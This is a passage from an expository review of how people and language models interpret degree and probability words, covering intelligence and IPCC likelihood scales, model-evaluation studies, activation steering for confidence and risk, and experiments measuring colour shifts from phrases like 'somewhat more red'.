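The words look more settled in pooled results. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions and settings differed, and they thought the words could be the basis for a common code. The exception was "possible", which some people place near zero and others near 50 per cent.

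Stable averages support the view that words have stable strengths, but they can hide a lot of disagreement. If half of readers think a word means 60 per cent and the other half think 90, the average in every large study will be 75, a value that no reader had in mind.

People give fairly similar numbers for some words. In *Perception of Probability Words*, Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's 2015 survey of 123 people, the middle half of the answers ran from 65 to 75 per cent for "likely", from 90 to 98 for "almost certain" and from 5 to 10 for "highly unlikely". Rounding explains part of this similarity, since about 86 per cent of all answers ended in 0 or 5.

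In the 1980s Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues developed a fuller way to record what a word means to one person. The person rates how well each probability fits the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For "likely", 50 per cent might fit slightly, 70 perfectly and 95 poorly. The ratings form a curve, called a membership function, which represents the word's meaning as a range of probabilities with a best fit and no sharp boundaries. For *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues collected these ratings from 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts.

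The average peak for "likely" was 69 per cent among the Canadians and 74 among the British, and for "very likely" it was 83 in both groups. The standard deviation for "likely" (a measure of spread around the average) was about 25 points among the Canadians and 20 among the British. Both figures are larger than the gap between the two words' averages, so one analyst's "likely" can easily be higher than another's "very likely". However, a few answers look like mistakes. "Remote chance" averaged 23 per cent among the Canadians with a standard deviation of 31, so some of them must have placed it far up the scale, perhaps because they misread the question.

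The evidence that context changes the meaning is more mixed than the evidence that people differ, at least within a single subject area. Research cited in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found that weather forecasters trained to use fixed numbers for particular phrases still interpret them differently when the context changes. Ho and colleagues suggest that an "unlikely" side effect may mean one thing for an ordinary painkiller and another for an experimental treatment of a fatal disease. But when Wark put some of the expressions into sentences from intelligence reports, the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the words alone.

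### Fixing meanings by decree

Kent could not standardise words of likelihood, but institutions have since done so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a table of likelihood terms. American intelligence agencies have a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and Britain's Defence Intelligence has its own list. The table below compares these with Kent's bands and the ranges from Wark's survey, all in per cent. Kent treated "highly likely" as a synonym of "almost certain".

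| Phrase | Kent | Wark | ICD 203 | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99 | 80–100 | 95–99 | over 90 | – |
| Very or highly likely | 87–99 | 75–95 | 80–95 | 75–85 | over 90 |
| Likely | 63–87 | 60–80 | 55–80 | 55–70 | over 66 |
| Unlikely | 20–40 | 10–30 | 20–45 | 15–20 | under 33 |
| Very or highly unlikely | – | – | 5–20 | under 10 | under 10 |

Ho and colleagues point out that the American and British lists disagree on every phrase, although the two countries' agencies work closely together. An event with an 18 per cent chance is "very unlikely" on the American list and "unlikely" on the British one. The IPCC's terms overlap, because any chance over 90 per cent is also over 66 per cent, so an author can call a near-certainty "likely" without breaking the rules.

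Readers do not reliably adopt the official meanings of probability words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability intended. Some saw only the words, some could also open the official table, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. Among those without numbers in the sentence, the median estimate for "very likely" was 86 per cent, below the official minimum of 90. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" both had a median of 33 per cent. Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing the range beside the word lowered the share of best estimates outside the official bands from 53 to 41 per cent.

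A later study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, used 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports almost 11,000 valid responses in total. In every sample, people interpreted the statements as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages.

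Wintle and colleagues tested ICD 203, whose bands don't overlap, on 924 people. Each person gave a lowest and a highest value for words in sentences from intelligence reports. The researchers divided the overlap between this range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1 to 15 per cent, when the standard is 5 to 20, shares 10 points out of 19 and scores 53 per cent. The average score was 32 per cent for words alone, 39 per cent with a link to the standard's table, and 66 per cent when the numbers were in brackets after the word. Fewer than half of the people with the link opened the table.

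A definition in a prompt is always available to the model, which gives prompts an advantage over these reports. But even readers who had the official range in the same sentence often kept part of their own meaning, so a bank shouldn't assume that a definition will replace what a model has learned from ordinary usage.

Official definitions of probability words work better when they follow usage. Ho and colleagues built a table from the Canadian analysts' membership functions and checked it against the British analysts' judgements. It matched 79 per cent of them, compared with 53 per cent for the American list and 56 per cent for Britain's own. This supports the view that the words have stable strengths, since the two groups evidently understood them in similar ways. A similar table for the IPCC's terms, built from the answers of members of the American public, matched at most half of the estimates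 in Britain and Australia. In that table "likely" runs from 40 to 75 per cent, so it includes events that will probably not happen.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews some of this research in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. It reports that the literature unanimously criticises using words alone, and recommends an adapted version of the IPCC's scale.

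### The standard that context supplies

Linguists have an explanation for why such words are hard to pin down. Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally set out an influential version in 2005. They treat a gradable adjective, such as "tall", as a kind of measurement that gives each thing a degree of height. A person counts as tall if that degree reaches a standard:

$$\text{height}(x) \ge s(C).$$

The standard $s$ depends on the comparison group $C$, which context has to supply. Someone 185 centimetres tall is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player. Similarly, an assistant that asks for confirmation of one payment in twenty may be cautious for an app that orders groceries and reckless for one that manages pensions. "Somewhat cautious" therefore doesn't specify an amount until context provides a standard.

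Kennedy and McNally's account of "very" conflicts more directly with Cliff's multipliers. They take "very tall" to mean tall compared with those who already count as tall. Suppose the tall people in a town are between 185 and 195 centimetres, those in a basketball league are between 205 and 225, and "very tall" begins halfway up each range. "Very" then raises the threshold by 5 centimetres in the town and 10 in the league. Cliff could accept that context changes how much caution "cautious" implies, as long as "very" always multiplied it by the same factor. If Kennedy and McNally are right, the effect of "very" depends on how widely the cautious cases are spread, so no single factor will fit every context.

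The bank's instruction is a comparative, so an assistant can become "more cautious" without being cautious by anyone's standard, just as the taller of two jockeys need not be tall. But the context still has to supply a starting level and a sense of what counts as a small change. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, make this point about probability, where "more likely" could describe a rise from 10 to 15 per cent or from 40 to 90.

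The argument is sound, but it covers only what the words mean without context, so it doesn't show that their effects vary in practice. If a bank gives its assistant the same kind of work every day, the standard implied by the context may be nearly the same each time, and "somewhat" could then have a very steady effect. Only measurement can show how much the effect varies between contexts.

### How models read the words

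Early language models could barely distinguish between estimative words. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a choice between a sentence with a fitting probability word and one with a word at least 40 points off. The models mostly scored near chance (50 per cent) and at best 63 per cent, while two researchers scored between about 90 and 97 per cent. Training RoBERTa on the tasks raised its scores to between 84 and 98 per cent.

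Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared later models with the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. They gave a model a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable the launch was. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 expressions, and the more capable GPT-4 differed on 12. GPT-4 matched the human median for "almost certain" and "about even" but was 15 points away for "likely". Some answers also depended on the language of the prompt. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-3.5's by 65, perhaps because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

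The most extensive comparison so far is the August 2026 study by Petridis and colleagues, which covers 19 models, from the small Llama 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each of eleven expressions conveys, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. The models' averages followed the human order and were close to the human values for most words, though usually a little higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for models and 37 for people, and the models also disagreed with one another most about this word.

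The models used "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. If the two words were equally far from 50 per cent, their values would add up to 100. The human averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, had already found that "likely" is closer to 50 per cent than "unlikely" is. A model that treats the two as opposites of equal strength therefore departs from ordinary usage.

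When the prompt also asked for an explanation, most models gave steadier answers, but the answers differed more between models. The explanations also revealed some strange failures. In one run, the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's readings agreed with its own choice of words. They gave the model a number and asked for a word that described it. In a separate query they returned the word and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials. A model that ignored the input and always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25. Even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few values. If it divides the scale into $k$ equal bands and always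 answers with the middle of the band, its average error is a quarter of a band's width, or

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}.$$

GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its minimum possible error was 1.7, and its actual error was 4.5. The error for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Tabach's budget experiments, was 15. Four models did worse than the constant answer of 50, and one of them, Mistral 7B, was indistinguishable from chance. A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that uses "unlikely" for a 40 per cent chance and converts "unlikely" back to 40 would score perfectly but mislead most of its users.

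These results weaken the analogy with people. Since Kent, the main evidence for this view has been that readers disagree, but the bank deals with one model at a time. Several of the more capable models gave almost the same number on every run for nearly every word. For such a model, each word has an amount, at least under one fixed prompt, and the bank would face such disagreement only when it switched models.

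But the prompts in that study had no context. Petridis and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Catarina Belem and others, in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People showed the same bias, but to a much smaller degree. A single model's reading of an expression can therefore be very steady from run to run and still change with the subject, as one would expect from the linguistic argument.

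### Whether order is enough

A defender of graded instructions can accept all this variation and still argue that the words keep their order. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, compared their results for seven expressions with those of an earlier study and found the same order but different numbers. An order is enough for many purposes. If the bank can watch the results, it can try "somewhat more cautious" and move up to "much more cautious" if necessary, without knowing what amount either phrase stands for.

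However, the order is less reliable than the averages suggest. In the 2009 IPCC experiment, 64 per cent of readers who saw no numbers in the sentences put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, as did 50 per cent of those who saw them. The task was probably harder than ordinary reading, because Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of the thirteen sentences with a negative term to balance the set. Three of those became double negatives, such as the statement that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. Even so, neighbouring terms are clearly easy to confuse. The Canadian analysts' average for "almost certainly" was less than one point above that for "very likely", and they put "remote chance" slightly above "very unlikely".

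A model can also get the order right without distinguishing between degrees. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4 twenty measurements, such as heights, and had it choose a word for the chance that the next one would fall within a given range. One score required only that GPT-4 never switch to a word for a lower chance as the actual chance rose. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but largely by choosing the same word every time. It scored much lower on a stricter measure that did not accept a constant answer. An assistant that responded identically to "slightly", "somewhat" and "much" would pass the bank's monotonic test in the same way.

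Trial and error also has limits. The bank can adjust "somewhat" over several quiet weeks, but it may need "much more cautious" for the first time in the middle of a fraud attack. It would then know that the response would be at least as strong as before, but not whether customers would still be able to pay their rent.

### Reading a word and acting on it

All these experiments on models test how the models match words with probabilities, usually on a scale the researchers supplied. As with magnitude estimation, success is only weak evidence that a model can produce behaviour of the right strength. An assistant told to be "somewhat more cautious" also has to apply the same reading of "somewhat" across many replies.

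The result also depends on the requests that arrive. Suppose the assistant blocks a transfer when it estimates the risk of fraud at over 60 per cent, and takes "somewhat more cautious" to mean lowering this limit to 50 per cent. On a normal day, perhaps 2 in every 1,000 transfers have an estimated risk between 50 and 60 per cent, but during a wave of scams, 30 might. The instruction would then block fifteen times as many additional transfers, even though the assistant interprets it in the same way.

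Conversely, a model that is poor at giving numbers for words might still adjust its behaviour well, just as a good editor can make a letter slightly more formal without being able to say what percentage "slightly" stands for. Tests of how a model interprets such words therefore can't show whether it adjusts its behaviour well or badly. Finding out requires tasks in which the word changes what the model does, such as Tabach's budgets or experiments that tell a model to hedge more and then examine its answers.

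## The view that degree should be set by numbers or internal controls

If nobody can say how much "somewhat" is, an operator might reasonably stop using the word. Recipes once called for "a moderate oven", and most of them switched to temperatures when home ovens got thermostats. Some researchers want the same change for language models. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, argue that the route from a verbal description to a level of behaviour is indirect and very sensitive to phrasing. They also object that ordinary training only pushes a quality up or down. They would rather give the model a target. If $\hat R(x)$ is the score of a reply $x$ on some quality, from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the score the user wants, the model should minimise

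$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(x)-\tau)^2\big].$$

If the target is 0.7, a reply that scores 0.9 is as bad as one that scores 0.5. This is the bank's demand that the size of a change be proportionate, measured against the requester's number. The difficulty is getting a model to hit that number.

### Numbers in the prompt

The smooth-control study by Zhou and colleagues tested phrases, not numbers. The requester chose one of ten numbered degrees, and the researchers' system replaced it with a phrase such as "a little bit angry" or "extremely enraged" before the model saw the request. For each model and quality, the researchers tried 20 candidates on practice questions and kept the best set.

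The test had 1,500 questions and covered five qualities (anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness). Zhou and colleagues fixed the range of intensity in advance, after looking at sample sentences, so they did not score how wide a range each model could cover. They scored how far each model was from the straight line that equal steps would produce, and how much it varied between questions. Both scores appear to be in levels, with one level worth about 140 Elo points for anger.

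GPT-4 did best overall, with an average error that ranged from 0.45 levels for happiness to 0.79 for conciseness. Its replies to different questions varied more than that, with a standard deviation above one level for every quality and 3.4 levels for conciseness, so a single reply could easily be off by a level even when the average was right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models may do worse, but their results for Llama 2, Meta's open model, are mixed. The largest version had bigger errors than the smallest for three qualities and smaller errors for two.

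The good results depended on fitting the phrases to the model. When the researchers used one list for every quality, from "extremely not" to "extremely", GPT-4's error doubled for anger and rose to 7.17 for conciseness. A model that always chose the wrong end of the range would have an average error of only 7.0, so if the figures are in levels, GPT-4's replies must often have fallen outside the intended range.

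*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did put numerals in the prompt. It gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, settings such as "formality: 2/7" for 100 writing requests, and GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of each reply from 1 to 7. Each extra point requested raised the rating by an average of 0.32 points, compared with one point if the model had followed the numbers exactly. Moving from 1/7 to 7/7 therefore changed the rating by about two points instead of six. GPT-5-mini agreed only moderately with human raters, and a judge that avoids the ends of the scale would make any method look weaker than it is.

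The same study tested a slider that works on the model's word probabilities. At each step, the system calculates how likely each possible next word is with an attribute such as "funny" in the prompt, and how likely it is without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities, $F$, is the effect of "funny" on that word. The slider multiplies this effect by $\lambda$:

$$\log p_\lambda = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda F.$$

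At $\lambda = 0$ the word "funny" has no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has its normal effect. At $\lambda = 2$, a word that "funny" normally makes three times as likely becomes nine times as likely, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With this method, each point on the scale raised the rating by 0.61, nearly twice as much as with numerals. The comparison favours the slider somewhat, because the researchers could choose how far each notch moved $\lambda$, whereas the prompt given to Qwen didn't specify how formal "2/7" was. The effect stopped growing when $\lambda$ passed about 3.3.

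Twelve people then used the two approaches to reproduce target texts, each with four required properties. On average, they matched 3.61 of the four with the new interface and 3.31 by typing instructions. The gain was small, and some of it may have come from the interface's menus and switches.

How useful a number in a prompt is depends on its scale. Probability has an agreed scale, which is probably why printing percentages beside the words helped readers in the experiments on climate and intelligence reports. "Caution: 7 out of 10" has no agreed scale. A model's training data includes many ratings out of ten, but many of these are for hotels and films, where a 7 can be faint praise. The operator could supply a scale by writing a sample reply for each number, though the samples would then do more than the numbers to set the degree of caution.

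Numbers are more useful when they count something. "Ask for confirmation before any transfer over £500" leaves the assistant little to interpret. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' interface likewise puts countable requirements, such as "3 paragraphs", straight into the prompt and uses sliders for qualities such as formality. The bank could replace part of "somewhat more cautious" with such thresholds, but hedging in answers about mortgage rates has no natural unit.

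### Steering confidence and risk from inside

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Activation steering adds another list, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. Multiplying the vector by a larger number shifts the activations further, and multiplying it by a negative number shifts them in the opposite direction.

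Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built such a vector for stated confidence. They asked models how confident they were of solving a question, using eleven versions of the prompt that called for different levels of confidence. For each question, they averaged the activations from answers above 75 per cent and subtracted the average from answers below 25 per cent. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in topic and difficulty. They averaged the results over all the questions to get a vector $v$, and rescaled it to the typical size of the activations at that layer, $\bar n$. The steered activation is then

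$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the push is half as large as a typical activation.

The table gives the average confidence, in per cent, that some of the models stated at each strength. Base models have had no training in following instructions. MATH and TruthfulQA are standard sets of test questions.

| Strength | Llama 3.1 8B base, MATH | Mistral 7B base, MATH | Qwen2.5 7B base, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned |
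|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 52.6 | 11.4 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 39.2 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 85.8 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 94.4 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 64.1 | 95.8 |

Miao and Ungar describe the relationship as approximately linear, which is fair for the Llama base model. Each step of 0.25 raised its stated confidence by 8 to 16 points. The same step raised Mistral's by 0 to 28 points, and Qwen's varied by less than 12 points across all seven settings.

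The last column matters most to an operator, because chat assistants run on instruction-tuned models. The tuned Llama's confidence rose from 39 to 86 per cent between −0.50 and −0.25, and hardly changed above that. If a degree word had produced this curve, critics would call the word unreliable. However, Miao and Ungar took the vector from the base model, and one from the tuned model might give smoother results.

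The method also still involves some prompting. The researchers used prompts to get a wide range of confidence from the model, which they needed before they could build the vector.

Steering can also change choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. They used these choices to measure how strongly the model favoured each gamble. They then predicted these preferences from the model's activations and used the weights from that prediction as the steering vector.

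They tested the vector on four classic choices, such as a certain $3,000 against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The model gambled more often when pushed one way along the vector and less often when pushed the other way. A second vector, built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "threat" with words such as "safety" and "caution", had little effect on the choices. That result supports the objection to relying on words, since the model's internal response to words about risk was a poor way to control how it acted.

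The effect may be overstated, because Zhu and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on those same four gambles. They also had the model rate how risky 150 activities were, including bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. The vector changed these ratings most at layer 8 but changed the choices most at layer 39. An operator who turned up "caution" at one layer might therefore get an assistant that describes more things as risky without acting equally carefully.

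### Giving the strength a unit

Zhu and colleagues used strengths from −900 to 900, and Miao and Ungar used −0.75 to 0.75. The numbers can't be compared because the two studies scaled their vectors differently. A strength setting also controls only how strongly a vector is applied, so researchers still have to measure the resulting behaviour.

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to shift a model's activations towards any of seven traits, including sycophancy, humour and apathy, by an adjustable amount. For each trait they tried 13 strengths on ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100. They fitted the scores with a curve that never falls as the strength rises. To request a score of 60, the user looks up the lowest strength at which the curve reaches 60. The researchers then checked the chosen strengths on ten new questions.

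On Qwen3-8B, requests for sycophancy of 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across all seven traits and three small models, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. That accuracy is impressive, but it covers only the targets the system could attempt, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and only 14 for Gemma.

Some targets were out of reach partly because the strengths ran only upwards from zero, so the system could not make a model less optimistic than it already was. A bank that wanted to make a timid assistant less timid would have the same problem. The system also missed some targets within reach by a wide margin. When Jin and colleagues asked for a score of 20 for making things up, Llama scored 38. All these scores are averages over 100 replies, so the one reply a customer sees may score differently.

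Researchers also have to measure the unit again for every model. A sycophancy score of 40 required a strength of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. When the researchers trained Qwen's controller further, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They recommend repeating the measurement after every update, which is also good advice for anyone who relies on degree words.

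Most of the precision here comes from measurement. An operator could measure the effects of ten phrases in the same way and pick the phrase whose effect is closest to the one wanted, as Zhou and colleagues did. Internal controls do have the clear advantage of allowing strengths between any two settings, while English has few words between "slightly" and "somewhat".

Zhang, Ye and colleagues correct the reply while the model is writing it. A small network predicts, from the text so far, what score the finished reply will get. If the prediction is off target, the system adjusts the model's activations to reduce the gap, so the adjustment changes as the reply develops. On two small open models, this method hit requested levels of qualities such as helpfulness and complexity more often than the methods they compared it with. Another AI model gave the scores, so a reply counts as "complexity 2"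 if that model rates it 2.

### Whether steering beats prompting

The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues is still the closest thing to a direct test of degree. They compared phrases with representation engineering, an early form of steering, on three small models. Phrases gave the smaller average error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and quality. But steering was much better at keeping replies to a consistent length. At a given level of conciseness, their length varied by less than one level with steering and by about three with phrases. Jin and colleagues' much newer method might reverse the overall result, but they compared it only with other forms of steering.

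Larger comparisons have mostly favoured prompting, though they test whether a quality appears, not how much of it appears. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models work 500 different concepts into their replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the best steering method 0.543. A simple steering method that subtracts one set of average activations from another scored 0.239. Stronger steering also made the replies steadily less relevant.

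Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that how well steering compares with prompting depends on how specific the request is. Across all their tasks, prompting Gemma 2 9B scored 3.10 out of 4, and the best steering method scored 2.56. Steering did very badly on some highly specific requests, such as including the word "hooray", but sometimes matched or beat prompting on broad aims, such as showing more enthusiasm. "More cautious" is a broad aim, so these averages probably understate how well steering would work for the bank.

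Steering methods are also improving. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features people can label. These had scored only 0.165 on AxBench, but with better-chosen features they come close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA scored 0.615, still well below prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) challenges prompting more directly. Its method trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, and it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas, although prompting remains stronger on complex instructions.

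### Who can use these controls

Activation steering requires access to the inside of the model, which Zhu and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. A bank could use it on an open model that runs on the bank's own machines, but generally not on a closed model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic. A customer who wants the assistant to be a little less wordy generally can't use it either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' slider has a similar limitation because it needs the model's word probabilities at every step.

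Developers can offer built-in settings in place of verbal instructions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let programmers choose low, medium or high verbosity and set how much the model reasons before it answers. Later that year, it let ChatGPT users choose more or less warmth. A developer can train a model to respond to such settings and test the results before release, but an operator can't do this for a word like "somewhat".

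However, developers decide which qualities get a setting, and general caution has not been an obvious candidate. The levels also have names such as "low" and "high", which are themselves words of degree. These names give the order of the settings but not the distance between them, so a bank that wants to know how much shorter "low" makes an answer about mortgages still has to count the words.

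## Whether a stronger word produces a change of the right size

A model may reliably change its behaviour more in response to "much" than to "somewhat" without either change being about the right size. The view that degree words have stable strengths predicts that both changes will be about the right size, while the view that they give only an order allows almost any size. To test these views, researchers need a task where the model gets the order right and they can measure how far each word moves it.

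### Getting the order right

Older models did not reliably capture even the order of degree words. In *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) tried to rank eight degree adverbs, from "hardly" to "completely", using the internal representations of two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Their best overall method gave a rank correlation with an order based on dictionary definitions of below 0.4 for two sizes of BERT and 0.64 for RoBERTa. The models also confused adverbs with negation. In sentences such as "If it is often special, then it is at least ___ special", the larger BERT filled the gap with a logically acceptable answer only 35 per cent of the time, largely because it often chose "not". Excluding negative answers raised the figure to 88 per cent, although common adverbs happened to be correct in many of the sentences.

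In *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave five text-to-speech systems instructions such as "Speak in a very high tone". They measured the loudness, pitch and speed of the resulting speech, and had listeners rate the strength of the emotion. Only OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably produced stronger effects as the adverb went from "slightly" to "extremely". The other four showed little difference between adverbs, and listeners sometimes heard speech from the weaker instruction as more intense. Individual listeners didn't agree closely (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the result depends on averages over many ratings. The study also had no standard for how much louder "extremely loud" should be, so it could test whether the effects came in the right order but not whether they were the right size.

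### Moving a colour by degrees

Colour makes it possible to measure the size of a change, because the distance between two colours can be calculated. In the main experiments of Loyola and colleagues, the model receives an instruction and the three coordinates of a starting colour, without a picture, and replies with three new coordinates. Each request starts a new session.

The coordinates belong to CIELAB, an international standard from 1976. $L$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. A higher $a$ is redder and a lower one greener, and a higher $b$ is yellower and a lower one bluer. The distance between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance,

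$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}.$$

The standard's designers wanted equal distances to look like equal differences, but they succeeded only approximately. For example, the formula exaggerates differences between vivid colours. The smallest distance that people notice is about 2.

Each instruction concerns one coordinate, so the step size is the change in that coordinate, negative if the change is in the wrong direction. Some replies describe colours that an ordinary screen can't show, so the researchers converted every reply to a displayable colour before measuring it. This conversion can shorten a step or shift the other coordinates.

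The first test of whether stronger phrases produce larger steps used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with twelve starting colours and six directions. When a few lines of the prompt explained what each coordinate did, all 288 replies moved in the requested direction. The stronger phrase produced the larger step in 210 of 216 comparisons between two phrases, and the other six were ties. Without those lines, 60 of the 288 replies did not move in the requested direction, and eight comparisons were reversed.

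The sizes were much less regular. The table gives Qwen's median step for each phrase in a pilot with twelve colours. The last column gives the midpoint between the steps for "somewhat" and "much"; for corrections larger than this, "much" is the better choice.

| Direction | "a little" | "somewhat" | "much" | "Much" is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 2.9 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| Darker | 4.0 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 20.1 |
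| More red | 1.1 | 5.1 | 75.8 | 40.5 |
| More green | 1.3 | 6.6 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| More yellow | 4.5 | 7.4 | 54.3 | 30.9 |
| More blue | 4.9 | 10.1 | 48.1 | 29.1 |

A larger run with 32 colours gave similar steps towards red, of about 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units.

"Much" is about 7.5 times as strong as "a little" for "darker" and about 67 times as strong for "more red", whereas under Cliff's rule the ratio between two words would be the same in every direction. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because CIELAB overstates differences between vivid colours and adding 76 units of redness usually produces a vivid colour. The prompt may also contribute, because it gives lightness a range of 100 and the other coordinates a range of 255, and "much" moved both lightness and redness by about 30 per cent of the stated range. But "much" moved colours towards green by only 12 per cent of the range,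 so the model was not simply changing each coordinate by a fixed share of its range, unless the conversion to displayable colours shortened the green steps.

### Making things worse in the right direction

The rule that a step does harm once it is more than twice the distance needed assumes that the model moves straight at the target. To allow for moves that drift off course, let $v$ be an arrow from the current colour to the target, and $u$ the move the model makes. After the move, the remaining error is the length of $v-u$, and its square is

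$$\lVert v-u\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,v\cdot u + \lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Subtracting the square of the old error gives the identity that Loyola and colleagues use:

$$\lVert v-u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,v\cdot u.$$

The product $v\cdot u$ equals $\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two arrows, and it is positive whenever the move is broadly towards the target. It reduces the error in proportion to the length of the move. The term $\lVert u\rVert^2$ increases the error with the square of that length, so a long enough move always does harm. The move helps only if

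$$\lVert u\rVert < 2\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta.$$

If a move points straight at the target, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the usual limit applies. The limit is half that for a move 60 degrees away from the target direction.

Suppose the target is 24 units redder than the current colour. A change of more than 48 units would then leave the colour further from the target than it started. "Much more red", which sounds right for a big correction, typically moves Qwen 76.3 units, so the colour ends up 52.3 units past the target and the error more than doubles. Both weaker phrases reduce the error, with "somewhat more red" leaving the colour 17.2 units short and "a little more red" 22.9 units short.

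The model can also overshoot when an instruction has no degree word. In another experiment, it guessed a colour from a name such as "faded old rose" and then received three rounds of corrections, such as "Make it darker and more green". Over 1,000 names, the average distance from the recorded colour fell from 42.3 to 22.2 units, but only 38 final guesses came within five units. In a related test, the starting guess for "dull toy red" was 2.4 units off, and a single correction in a valid direction made it between 28 and 47 units worse, depending on the format of the model's answer. This shows that a correction in a valid direction can make a close guess much worse, but one case can't show how often this happens.

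The 52-unit error may not be the model's fault, because nobody asked people how far "much more red" should go. A neutral grey has an $a$ value of 0 and the purest red on an ordinary screen has about 80, so a step of 76 turns grey into something close to the reddest colour available. Some people might want exactly that from "much", in which case the mistake could lie with whoever used the word for a gap of only 24. Either way, the result is not what the requester intended.

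### Choosing the word to fit the model

Loyola and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require deciding who is right about "much". They measure what each phrase does to a particular model, then choose the phrase whose typical step is closest to the change they want. If $m_q$ is the median step for phrase $q$ and $\rho$ is the correction still needed, the chosen phrase is

$$q^* = \arg\min_q\,\lvert m_q - \rho\rvert.$$

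For the target 24 units away, the instruction is "somewhat more red". A program that knows the target chooses the instruction, which is all the model sees.
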